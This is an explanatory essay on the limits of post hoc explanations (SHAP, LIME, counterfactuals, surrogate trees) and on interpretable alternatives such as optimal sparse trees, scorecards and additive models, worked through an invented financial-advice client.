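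A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a client's features that would have changed the result. Measured on the network's scales, the nearest client to Maria with a prediction of 50% is a 55-year-old with 4.8 months' cash. Maria is three years older and can't change her age, so the firm would hold it fixed and search over cash alone, which gives 5.8 months. Anyone can verify this by running the network once more.

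To build a surrogate tree, the firm trains a decision tree on the network's predictions instead of on what past clients did. Suppose the surrogate has the same questions as the firm's own tree, about six months' cash and age 55, and recommends the same portfolio as the network for 900 of the 1,000 clients, including Maria. The two disagree about a 50-year-old with two months' cash. The network predicts 64% for him and recommends the cautious portfolio, while the surrogate recommends the standard one. An adviser who used the surrogate to explain his cautious portfolio would be giving him the reasons for the standard portfolio.

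### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

SHAP, the most widely used method, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. A feature's Shapley value is its share of the gap between one prediction and a baseline, averaged over the orders in which features can be added. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the usual formula:

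φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every set J of features that leaves out feature j, and d is the number of features. v(J) is the model's average prediction when the features in J have Maria's values and the others take the values of baseline clients. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in J come before j, which is always ½ when there are two features.

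The two-unit network never predicts less than about 30% for anyone, so the firm's larger network, which uses the same two features and also gives Maria 71%, makes a more realistic example. Suppose its average predictions are:

| Features set to Maria's values | Baseline: all clients | Baseline: clients with under six months' cash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Cash only | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Age only | 0.40 | 0.69 |
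| Both | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With all clients as the baseline:

cash = ½ [(0.50 − 0.30) + (0.71 − 0.40)] = 0.255

age = ½ [(0.40 − 0.30) + (0.71 − 0.50)] = 0.155

The two values add up to 0.41, the gap between Maria's prediction and the average. Her savings are the main reason. With low-cash clients as the baseline:

cash = ½ [(0.56 − 0.55) + (0.71 − 0.69)] = 0.015

age = ½ [(0.69 − 0.55) + (0.71 − 0.56)] = 0.145

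Now her age is the main reason and her savings hardly count, although the network, her details and the 71% have not changed. Both calculations are correct. The first explains why Maria scores higher than the average client, and the second explains why she scores higher than other people with little cash, among whom her four months are unremarkable. An adviser who tells her only that "the main reason was your savings" leaves out that this is true in comparison with the average client.

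The Shapley formula doesn't determine which baseline the firm should use. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares each refused borrower with applicants who passed, and notes that values that add up exactly show only that they account for the chosen comparison. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, note that official guidance lets American lenders compare a refused applicant with the average applicant or with people who only just passed, among other methods.

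Smaller technical choices can also change the explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a lender that wants to know whether its model refused a 30-year-old woman because of her age. Age looks important if the lender runs SHAP on exact ages, and less important if it first groups ages into bands, although the model is the same. SHAP also has to mix one client's features with another's. With the 507 inputs of the panic-selling study, some mixtures would describe people who could not exist, such as a 23-year-old who has held an account for 40 years.

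With that many inputs, an exact calculation by the general formula needs 2⁵⁰⁶ combinations for every feature, so programs use samples instead, which vary between runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on a network that had confidently refused an applicant in a German credit dataset. In one run, the top three reasons were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the state of the applicant's current account and credit history. The team used 100 baseline cases, as SHAP's tutorials commonly do, and found large changes in the top-ranked features between runs on several datasets and types of model, even for confident predictions.

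More sampling should reduce this problem, and it is more practical for an adviser than for a lender. One of the team's runs took about 24 hours for 9,000 borrowers, or just under ten seconds each. A firm explaining one client's advice could repeat the calculation a hundred times in about a quarter of an hour and see whether the main reason stays the same. If it changes, the adviser shouldn't name a main reason.

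### Would a faithful explanation make the network unnecessary?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model for every client would compute the same thing, so the firm could use it and discard the model. An explanation that doesn't always match gives some clients a false account. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for a tenth of them. Rudin concludes that since nobody knows whether a given explanation is one of the wrong ones, nobody can trust it or the model behind it.

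The argument is largely right for surrogate trees. If the surrogate had matched the network for all 1,000 clients and kept doing so for new ones, Maria's firm would have no reason to keep the network. The point about trust needs a correction, because the adviser can run both models on Maria's details and see whether they agree. But two models can agree about a client for different reasons. Rudin's example is a linear model of COMPAS risk scores built by the news organisation ProPublica. The linear model used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. Rudin prefers to call such models "summaries of predictions".

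Rudin's argument is weaker against explanations that don't try to reproduce the whole model, because it considers only complete copies and false accounts, and an explanation can be partial but true. For example, "With 5.8 months' cash, the network would have put you at 50%" is exactly true, yet nobody could use it to score other clients. Correctly computed Shapley values are also true answers to a precise question.

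The client may also be able to infer very little from a partial account. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some way the model might treat other people that the prediction alone does not rule out. They proved that exact Shapley values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the depth has a known limit. This is because Maria's Shapley values depend only on the overall average and on the predictions for people who share one of her exact feature values. A deep enough tree can therefore make any predictions for a finite list of other clients and leave her values unchanged.

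The result for counterfactuals is similar. Suppose the firm tells Maria that 5.8 months of savings would bring her below 50%, and she saves seven to be safe. In an arbitrarily complicated model, seven months could put her back above 50%. She can rule this out only if she knows that the model's predictions change smoothly or in few steps. A counterfactual does tell her about other cases if it comes with a guarantee that no smaller change would alter the result, because then everyone closer to her than the counterfactual gets the same recommendation she does. Most programs search for counterfactuals by trial and error and can't guarantee this.

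These theorems assume that the client knows almost nothing about the model. The one about Shapley values also assumes that features are measured so finely that no two people share a value, which isn't true of ages in whole years. A real network trained on 1,000 clients is probably much smoother than the worst case. But a firm that relies on this smoothness should check it, and if it can show that the model is simple, it nearly has an interpretable one. This argument is better than Rudin's, though it leads to a similar conclusion.

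### Disagreement, and what no method can do

Practitioners often run several explanation methods on the same prediction and get different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, 21 of whom had encountered such disagreements. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted against the applicant in one explanation and in his favour in another.

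The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on models trained with COMPAS records and German credit data. For a network trained on seven COMPAS features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on the credit data, which has 20 features, and at least as much on networks as on logistic regressions. The team also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

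Some of this disagreement is harmless. LIME measures how the prediction changes near a client and SHAP compares her with a baseline, so they can differ without either being wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. This would make reports more consistent, but agreement between two methods doesn't show that either answers the client's question. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) adds that, since no single explanation is correct, a firm that wants to hide something can choose a misleading one.

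Some limits hold however much computing a firm buys. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties that SHAP has. The values must add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline. And if the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, each feature must get the value it would get from its own curve. Suppose a client uses such values to work out whether raising a feature would raise or lower her prediction. For models as flexible as a moderately sized network, the researchers proved that her rule for reading the values must satisfy:

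sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is her worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour she is looking for when the model has it, and specificity is her worst-case chance of ruling it out when the model doesn't. Tossing a coin would score 0.5 on each, so she can't be sure of doing better than chance.

An invented network shows how this can happen. Suppose that, for clients of Maria's age, it predicts 71% with four months' cash, 75% with five, and 20% with eight or more. If most clients have eight months or more, Maria's cash gets a large positive Shapley value, because her prediction is far above theirs. She would naturally conclude that saving another month's cash would help, but it would raise her prediction to 75%.

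Trained networks might be better behaved than this, so the team trained ten networks on each of five sets of tabular data, one of them credit approvals, and asked whether raising or lowering a feature slightly would increase the prediction. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every case. LIME and simple slopes sometimes did much better, though not reliably. The researchers recommend skipping such summaries and querying the model directly. Maria's adviser can enter five, six, seven and eight months of cash and read off the predictions, which takes seconds and answers her question about the model exactly. Querying gets harder with many features at once. The researchers estimate that a user needs about 20,000 runs to find out whether a fairly smooth model responds to small changes in any of ten features, with a detection rate above 90%.

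Correlated features cause a separate problem when firms retrain their models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable when the firm retrains, and complete, meaning that it places every feature above or below every other. If two features carry nearly the same information, training sometimes produces a model that relies more on the first and sometimes one that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking has to change with the model, so a stable one must either misdescribe one of the models or leave the two features tied.

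Their example is a lender that uses income and the ratio of debts to income. Over 20 retrainings on the same data, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the ratio first the other half, so the reason given to a refused applicant depends on a random number. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the SHAP values over at least 25 models reduces the rate of reversals to below 1% and shows interchangeable features as tied. The average better reflects what the data can show, but it describes all of those models, and only one of them scored the applicant. The lender could fix this by scoring applicants with the average of the models' predictions.

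Treating the correlated features as a group also helps, because an explanation that cites "your income and debts" stays true whichever one the model used. The lender has to calculate a single value for the group, because this generally differs from the sum of the separate values, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes.

### How the tools did on credit models

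FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and the Stanford professors Blattner and Spiess ran the most thorough public test of these tools in lending. They gave software companies the same credit models, built from real American credit records, and a list of 3,000 applicants whose predicted chance of default was above 10%. For each applicant, the companies had to name the four features that contributed most to the refusal. The researchers also ran open-source versions of SHAP and LIME, giving nine sets of answers in total.

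Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the researchers tested the explanations indirectly. In the neighbour test, they looked for other applicants who closely resembled the refused one on the four named features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should refuse the neighbours too. In the change test, they moved the four features in a favourable direction where possible and counted how many applicants the model would then accept. Four features chosen at random served as a benchmark. The complex models were boosted trees and a large network, both with hundreds of features.

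| | Complex models: neighbours accepted | Complex models: accepted after changes | Logistic regression: neighbours accepted | Logistic regression: accepted after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest values that raised risk | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random features | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, the best SHAP tools clearly picked out features that set refused applicants apart, while LIME was only slightly better than chance. LIME did far better on the logistic regression, as expected, since it fits a weighted sum. The comparison isn't quite fair to LIME, because two of its three versions ranked features by absolute size and so could name features that had counted in the applicant's favour. SHAP tools that ranked features this way also did much worse than the other SHAP tools, with up to 24% of neighbours accepted. A lender can therefore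 choose a good method and still give applicants poor reasons because of one setting.

The tasks differ, so these results need not contradict the experiments in which SHAP was no better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues asked which way a small change in one feature would move a prediction. Blattner and Spiess asked which features separate refused applicants from others. Their change test already assumed which direction was favourable. SHAP compares a person with a baseline, so it is probably better suited to Blattner and Spiess's task.

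The tools also produced different explanations for the same applicant. For the complex models, the four-feature lists from two of the better SHAP tools had only 1.8 features in common on average, and those from two LIME tools had only 0.3. Grouping similar features, such as different measures of late payment, raised the SHAP figure to about 2.3.

The companies' second task was to find changes that would get each applicant accepted within a year. For the logistic regression, they proposed an average of eight changes, which worked for 80% of applicants. For the large network, they proposed an average of 137, which worked for 27%. The most successful tool on that network worked for 73% of applicants, but it proposed 538 changes per person. Many of the proposed changes were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data. For about a third of applicants, the proposed changes involved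 none of the four features given as reasons for the refusal.

The researchers could show that some tools beat chance, but not that the named features were the true main reasons. Their data supplier hid the names of some features from the companies, and the researchers didn't test how lenders turn features into the wording that applicants read. They also didn't compare black boxes explained afterwards with models built to be interpretable, which is the choice Maria's firm faces.

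### Where these explanations are good enough

Defenders of post hoc explanation can answer several of these objections. The sampling problem does not arise for many of the models lenders use. Seet and colleagues point out that the program TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values efficiently for boosted trees and random forests, because each question in a tree uses only one feature. For networks, programs generally have to approximate. A firm that uses boosted trees and fixes its baseline will get the same values for Maria every time, at least until it retrains the model. It still has to choose the baseline and tell her what it is.

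Explanations are also useful to the people who build models. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats them as signals to use alongside other checks, and Günther and colleagues accept that their negative results matter less for debugging and exploring data. If SHAP ranked clients' account numbers among the main reasons for their predictions, the firm's staff would have good reason to investigate, and a false alarm would take up an afternoon. But a low ranking proves little because, as Bilodeau and colleagues show, a feature can get a value of zero while the prediction still responds to it. Staff who are worried about a particular feature would do better to vary it and see whether the prediction changes.

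An explanation can also be adequate for a narrow purpose that the firm has stated in advance. Credit notices are the best example, since the law requires only a few principal reasons. The best tools in the FinRegLab study were reasonably good at finding features that set refused applicants apart. But several tools on the market would have failed, so a lender can rely on this defence only if it has tested its own tool on its own model.

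*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) finds that counterfactuals and LIME are of limited value for contesting a decision, although counterfactuals are a common way to tell people how to get a different one in future. From "5.8 months of cash", Maria learns what to aim for and that the model used her savings, so she can correct the figure if it is wrong. But the counterfactual gives her no grounds for arguing that the advice was bad despite a correct figure. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that when a human makes the final decision with a model's help, the person affected also needs to know how the human used the prediction. Maria can't learn how much weight her adviser gave to the 71% from a method that examines only the network.

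### What the adviser can truthfully tell Maria

Using the figures above, the adviser could base one honest statement on each method, provided he doesn't let Maria draw the conclusion in the last column:

| Method | What he can say | What doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | "For people very close to you in age and savings, the model's estimate falls by about 10 points for each extra month of cash." | That the same slope holds for large changes |
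| SHAP | "The model puts you 41 points above our average client. By a standard way of dividing up that gap, about three fifths comes from your savings." | That savings would be the main reason in any other comparison, or that saving more would lower the estimate |
| Counterfactual | "With 5.8 months' cash and nothing else changed, the model would have put you at 50%, the line between our two portfolios." | That saving more would make her less likely to sell |
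| Surrogate tree | "A simple set of rules recommends the same portfolio as our model for nine clients in ten, including you. Under those rules, you get the cautious portfolio because you are over 55 and have under six months' cash." | That the model used those rules |

The counterfactual is probably the most useful of these to Maria, because it is short, the firm can check it with one run of the network, and it doesn't depend on a baseline. Before treating 5.8 months as a threshold, the adviser should also run the network at six, seven and eight months. The surrogate's rules are the easiest to mistake for the real reason behind the prediction, because they are the easiest to understand.

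All four statements describe the network correctly, but Maria could accept them all and still ask why the network's estimate should decide her portfolio. The firm's second network is equally accurate and puts her at 44%. If the adviser ran the same methods on that network, he would get four equally true statements supporting the standard portfolio.

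## Which interpretable models could an adviser use instead?

Maria's firm could give her adviser a model he can show her instead of trying to explain its networks. It already has the three-leaf tree, which a computer grew greedily from two features. Newer methods build better trees, and other readable models add up points or curves instead of sorting clients into groups.

### Putting a price on each leaf

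An optimal sparse tree is the tree with the lowest total of:

error + λ × number of leaves

Error is the share of past clients that the tree misclassifies. The firm chooses λ, the penalty for each leaf. The table compares the firm's tree with a tree that uses only cash and with a single-leaf tree, which predicts that no client sells.

| Leaves | Error | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|
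| 3 | 0.23 | **0.26** | 0.335 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.28 | **0.33** |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.335 |

At λ = 0.01, a leaf is worth adding if it corrects more than 10 of the 1,000 predictions. The question about age corrects 30, so the tree keeps it. At λ = 0.035, a leaf has to correct more than 35, so the tree drops the age question but keeps the one about cash, which corrects 40. Maria would then hear only that, of 400 clients with under six months' cash, 220 sold.

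The shorter tree is easier to explain and only three points less accurate, but using it would leave clients worse off overall. On the earlier invented figures, moving a client who would have sold gains her £2,500, and moving one who would have held on costs him £3,500. The three-leaf tree moves 160 sellers and 90 others, for a total gain of £85,000. The two-leaf tree moves 220 sellers and 180 others, for a total loss of £80,000. A firm also can't copy λ from other people's work. *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (2026) tries values from 0.0001 to 0.01, with at most five levels of questions. With 1,000 clients, a λ of 0.0001 makes the penalty for a leaf a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, so the search would add a leaf to correct the prediction for a single client.

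A greedy program never computes this total, and it can miss two questions that help only when asked together. Suppose the firm has four equally large groups of clients. 80% sold in each of two groups, retired renters and working homeowners, and 20% sold in each of the other two. Neither retirement nor home ownership helps alone, because half of all retired clients and half of all renters sold. A greedy program with two levels of questions would start with an irrelevant feature that looked slightly better by chance, and would be right about half the time. A search over whole trees would find both questions and be right 80% of the time.

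Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, proved that in the worst case a greedy tree can be little better than random guessing on data where their own method is almost perfect. The difference is smaller on real data. In the studies they cite, optimal trees were on average one to two percentage points more accurate than greedy trees, although the gap reached ten points on some datasets. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) likewise found that optimal trees are smaller and more accurate on average. They were no more prone to overfitting than greedy trees, but they needed careful tuning.

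*Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Hu, Rudin and Seltzer, 2019) introduced the first practical program for finding the best tree from yes-or-no features. Such programs save time by proving that they can skip most trees. Once the search has found the three-leaf tree with a total of 0.26, it can skip every tree with 26 or more leaves, because the leaves alone would bring the total to at least 0.26. It can also leave unsplit any group in which the tree makes 10 mistakes or fewer.

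Babbar and colleagues' SPLIT method saves more time by searching thoroughly near the top of the tree and choosing splits greedily lower down, where this does little harm. It then replaces the greedy parts with optimal ones. On bicycle rental records, it took about ten seconds, while an established optimal solver took about a thousand.

SPLIT did much worse when other researchers tested it. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025) compared tree methods on 26 datasets, and SPLIT averaged 80.3% accuracy against 85.2% for CART, the standard greedy method. One possible reason is that every feature must be converted into yes-or-no questions before SPLIT runs, and SPLIT can't use a cut-off that this step left out. A firm that wants to use SPLIT should first compare it with a greedy tree on its own clients' data.

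Upadhya and Cohen's own method lets each question split a feature at several points. For example, one question could separate clients with less than two months' cash or more than 24 months' from the rest, while an ordinary tree would need two. Their trees averaged 86.3%, or 87.8% when a question could have three answers. They acknowledge that such questions are harder to read, and nobody has yet tested them on users.

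A year later, the same researchers combined these richer questions with an optimal search in *Literati* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2026). The trees averaged 90.6% accuracy on new cases across 24 datasets, against 87.6% for CART. Most of the gain seems to come from the search. With three levels of questions, the optimal search raised accuracy on the training records from 79.6% to 83.6%, and allowing richer questions added only about half a point. The program proved it had found the best tree in every run with three levels, but in only a quarter of runs with five, given an hour each. The proof covers only trees built from a limited list of cut-offs.

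Optimal trees can be as unstable as greedy ones. Before the auditor's two corrections in the first section, a two-leaf tree based on cash made 260 mistakes and one based on daily account checking made 262. After the corrections the numbers are reversed, so the optimal two-leaf tree splits on account checking instead of cash. Babbar and colleagues offer a more useful remedy, a fast way to list many near-best trees. On ten resampled versions of a home-equity loan dataset, their method cut the computing time from 93 minutes to under six. With such a list, the firm could check whether Maria's portfolio depends on which good tree it happened to pick.

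Some trees on the list will have different structures but make the same predictions. A tree that splits clients by age, and then splits both groups by cash, can give each client the same prediction as the firm's tree, but with four leaves instead of three. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) gives a method for reducing a small tree to the smallest one that always makes the same predictions, which would spare clients unnecessary questions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes decision diagrams, in which paths can rejoin, so similar clients end up in one large group rather than several small ones.

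### A score that Maria can add up

A scorecard gives points for each fact about a client and adds them up. Maria's firm might use this one:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Every client | −2.2 |
| Under six months' expenses in cash | +1.8 |
| Aged 55 or over | +1.0 |

Maria's score is −2.2 + 1.8 + 1.0 = 0.6. The function σ from the first section converts this into a probability of about 65%. With six months' cash, she would lose the 1.8 points and score −1.2, which gives a probability of about 23%.

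Like the tree, the scorecard only compares her with other clients, so it doesn't show that saving for two more months would cut her risk by 42 points.

In *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) warn that the points their models assign are contributions to a score, not causal effects. Their heart failure score gives smokers 1.1 points, which means roughly triple the risk, and they expect this figure would be smaller if the data included exercise and social factors.

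The scorecard can also be checked against the firm's records:

| Clients | Number | Actually sold | Tree | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under six months' cash, 55 or over | 250 | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| Under six months' cash, under 55 | 150 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Six months' cash or more, 55 or over | 250 | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Six months' cash or more, under 55 | 350 | 11% | 13% | 10% |

The scorecard recommends the same portfolio as the tree for every client. It ranks clients slightly better, with an AUC of 0.77 against 0.76, because it separates the last two groups. But it gives older clients with enough cash a 23% chance of selling, when only 16% of them sold. This is because being 55 or over makes more difference among clients with little cash, and a scorecard has to give age the same points for everyone. The points that best fit all 1,000 clients are about −2.2, 2.0 and 0.7, which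 give Maria a 62% chance of selling with four months' cash and 18% with six. The firm's version fits clients with little cash better, which is defensible if only their portfolios are in doubt.

A firm can produce a scorecard by fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights, but rounding reduces accuracy. Georgantas and Richiardi instead use boosted trees with one question each. Because no question depends on the answer to another, their program can add up all the trees with the same question and print the total as points. On the home-equity data, their scorecard had an AUC of 0.776, compared with 0.789 for logistic regression and 0.801 for boosted trees. For yes-or-no outcomes, their scorecards used 17 rules on average, while an older scorecard method needed 41.

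Other programs search directly for the best small whole numbers. Maria's card could give two points for low cash and one for age, with the cautious portfolio at three. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, choose the numbers that lead to the best decisions, using a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

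TP is the number of clients the firm rightly moves to the cautious portfolio, FP is the number it moves needlessly, and N is the total number of clients. The threshold t is the chance of selling at which moving a client breaks even, which was 58% on the earlier figures. The scorecard and the three-leaf tree both have a net benefit of 0.16 − 0.09 × 1.4 = 0.034. The two-leaf tree's is −0.032, so the firm could have seen from this measure that it should avoid that tree. Chi and Birbil's program adds up net benefit over several thresholds, which helps when a firm isn't sure of its costs.

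### Curves instead of points

A scorecard treats a client with no cash and one with five months' worth alike. An additive model can replace the points with a curve for each feature:

score = constant + f₁(cash) + f₂(age) + …

According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), scorecards are a special case of additive models. With a more general additive model, the adviser could show Maria a graph for each feature with her position marked, and her predicted chance of selling would no longer need to jump on her 55th birthday.

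An explainable boosting machine is a popular additive model. The program fits a very small tree to one feature at a time and cycles through all the features up to ten thousand times, making only a tiny correction at each step. It then adds up the trees for each feature to make that feature's curve.

Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, tested this method on Lending Club, an American platform for loans between individuals. They trained on loans made up to July 2015 and tested on later ones, which is closer to how lenders use models than most of the comparisons above. With all the features, the explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.674, boosted trees 0.669 and logistic regression 0.665. They didn't tune the models extensively, so the small lead over boosted trees may not be meaningful, but the readable model showed no sign of losing accuracy.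 Adding more than the first ten of over 80 features hardly improved performance.

An additive model can include interactions by adding a term for a pair of features, which the adviser can show as a coloured grid. Seet and colleagues point out that without such terms, these models lose accuracy on data in which interactions dominate. Interactions didn't dominate the Lending Club data, where adding nine pairs improved one measure of accuracy by at most 0.4%. The grid for one pair also looked absurd, because it seemed to show that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large ones. The term corrects the separate curves for income and loan size, which both made sense, so the complete prediction may have been reasonable. But a borrower who saw only the grid would be misled, and Schwartz and colleagues suggest that lenders can sometimes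 leave interactions out.

Features that move together cause more trouble. If the firm added Maria's income, which usually rises with cash, one fit might attribute most of the prediction to cash and another to income, as happened with the lender's two features in the last section.

In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) fitted additive models to artificial data using two different sets of three features. Only one set contained the features that had produced the outcome, but the average errors were 0.528 and 0.539, so accuracy was little help in telling which set was right. They conclude that experts have to choose the features, and suggest giving them several good models to compare.

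### Stopping predictions from moving the wrong way

Curves fitted to few clients rise and fall with random variation in the data. Suppose 30 of 50 older clients with four months' cash sold, and 33 of 50 with five months' cash did. A flexible model would raise the prediction from 60% to 66% as savings grow, and Maria would reasonably ask why saving more counts against her. The difference of three clients could easily be chance.

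A monotonic constraint lets a prediction move in only one direction as a feature increases. If the firm requires that more cash never raises the predicted chance of selling, the simplest solution is to pool the two groups, which gives both a predicted chance of 63%. In a scorecard, Chi and Birbil allow only positive points for a feature that experts know raises the risk. Common boosting programs can reject any split that would break the constraint.

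The constraint also makes counterfactuals safer. In the last section, 5.8 months' cash would put Maria below the 50% line, but she couldn't be sure that seven months' cash would keep her there. With a constraint on cash, seven months' must also keep her below the line if her other details stay the same. The constraint doesn't make a complicated model readable, though.

Constraining the model so that larger cash reserves never raise the predicted chance of selling could hide a real pattern. Some people keep two years' expenses in cash because market falls frighten them, and they may be especially likely to sell. The firm should look at the unconstrained curve first, and constrain it only if any rises are small or based on few clients. The effect of age has no obvious direction, so the firm should probably leave that curve unconstrained.

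### Networks built to be readable

Some researchers try to keep a network's accuracy while making its reasoning visible. XNNTab (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) starts with an ordinary network. A small second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the outputs of the last hidden layer as a combination of patterns, few of which should be active for any one person. For each pattern, another program writes a short rule describing the training cases that activate it most strongly. The final prediction is a weighted sum of the patterns.

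The table shows macro F1 scores for five of the seven datasets. Macro F1 counts every outcome equally, however rare, and is 1 for perfect predictions. The last column shows the average number of patterns active in a prediction.

| Task | XNNTab | Boosted trees | Single tree | Logistic regression | Active patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, 1,000 loans | 0.700 | 0.716 | 0.645 | 0.701 | 19 |
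| Bank customers who leave | 0.752 | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.601 | 33 |
| High or low income | 0.795 | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.782 | 29 |
| Hand gestures | 0.634 | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.224 | 32 |
| Type of forest | 0.878 | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.476 | 115 |

XNNTab clearly beat the simpler models on the gesture data, but logistic regression did just as well on the credit data, which had as many cases as Maria's firm has clients. The single trees could have up to 20 levels of questions, so many of them were probably unreadable too.

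Elhadri and colleagues call XNNTab "fully interpretable", but it doesn't meet the definition in the first section. A client would have to read 19 rules to follow an average credit prediction, far more than people can hold in mind. Some of the rules are nearly duplicates. On the income data, two rules describe unmarried people with the same limited education, one covering those aged 37 or under and the other those aged 34 or under. The same team acknowledge in an earlier paper, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), that they could prune several rules.

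The larger problem, which pruning wouldn't solve, is that the network predicts from the strength of each pattern, not from the rules. It computes that strength in hidden layers that nobody can read, so XNNTab is better described as a black box with a readable last step. The researchers acknowledge that the rules, which only describe who tends to activate each pattern, are post hoc and incomplete. On the income data, one rule covered 76% of the people who strongly activated its pattern, and another covered only 24%. Some patterns have no rule but still affect the prediction. The adviser could tell Maria that a pattern labelled "over 55 with little cash" added 0.8 to her score, but not why it added 0.8 rather than 0.3.

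*Symbolic Branch Networks* (Rodríguez-Salas, 2025) builds a network from a collection of decision trees, with one unit for each path. The network matched or beat boosted trees on most of 28 datasets. Each unit is connected only to the features on its path, but the network doesn't keep the trees' cut-offs, so Maria's adviser could say that a unit used her cash and age, but not that six months was the cut-off.

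Neural additive models are a better choice for an adviser who wants a readable network. They use a separate small network for each feature and add up the results, so the firm can plot exactly what each network computes. But they share the weaknesses of other additive models. Seet and colleagues note that they can't represent interactions between features, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their flexibility worsens the problem of overlapping features.

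### What a readable model costs to build

Building an interpretable model usually takes more human effort than computing time, because someone who knows the clients has to choose the features, inspect the curves and decide which oddities are errors. Schwartz and colleagues, for example, removed features that largely repeated others, but kept the ten most important even when these overlapped, because dropping one often made predictions worse.

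Simple models also depend more on features that people prepare by hand. One example is "months of expenses in cash", which the firm calculates by dividing a client's savings by her monthly spending. A tree given only savings and spending would need many questions to approximate that division, while a large network might learn it on its own. This feature is also easier to understand than the raw figures, but not all hand-made features are.

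Chi and Birbil capped extreme values, replaced incomes with their logarithms and reduced age to a yes-or-no feature before building a scorecard from the records of 150,000 borrowers. A borrower who can check her income may not recognise its logarithm. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that such preparation can change what a feature means, and that additive models are highly interpretable only if they are simple enough. An additive model with ten curves and nine grids would give Maria 19 pictures to study, the same as the number of rules XNNTab has for a loan.

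The firm must also test a readable model as thoroughly as a black box. The two-leaf tree was easy to understand, but it would have cost clients £80,000. Its explanation to Maria would have been accurate, and she would have found nothing wrong with it, because the tree would have harmed other, younger clients by moving them for no good reason.

### Keeping a black box in the background

A firm can use both kinds of model, a black box to find patterns and a readable model to support the advice. Schwartz and colleagues trained boosted trees on all the Lending Club features, ranked the features by their Shapley values, and fitted an explainable boosting machine to the top ten. The weaknesses of Shapley values matter less here, since a poor ranking would produce a less accurate model, which the firm could detect by testing. The black box may not have been necessary, though, because logistic regression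 and the explainable boosting machine ranked the features in much the same way. The team preferred boosted trees for this step mainly because they were fastest.

*SHAPoint* (2025) turns a black box's Shapley values into a scorecard. For each chosen feature, a small tree divides people into bands with similar Shapley values, and each band gets a whole number of points. An example scorecard for heart disease uses three features and 11 rules, and the share of patients with the disease rises from about 25% at the lowest scores to over 85% at the highest. The scorecard is itself a model, so a firm can judge it by what happened to patients or clients, regardless of what the black box predicted.

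The other arrangement is to let the black box flag cases for a person to review. Suppose Maria's firm bases its advice on the tree but also runs the network, and the two recommend different portfolios for 100 of the 1,000 clients. Exactly one of them is right in each of these cases. Since the network is right for 30 more clients than the tree, it is right for 65 of the 100 and the tree for 35. The flagged cases are therefore worth discussing, but the network is wrong too often for the firm to adopt its recommendations without review.

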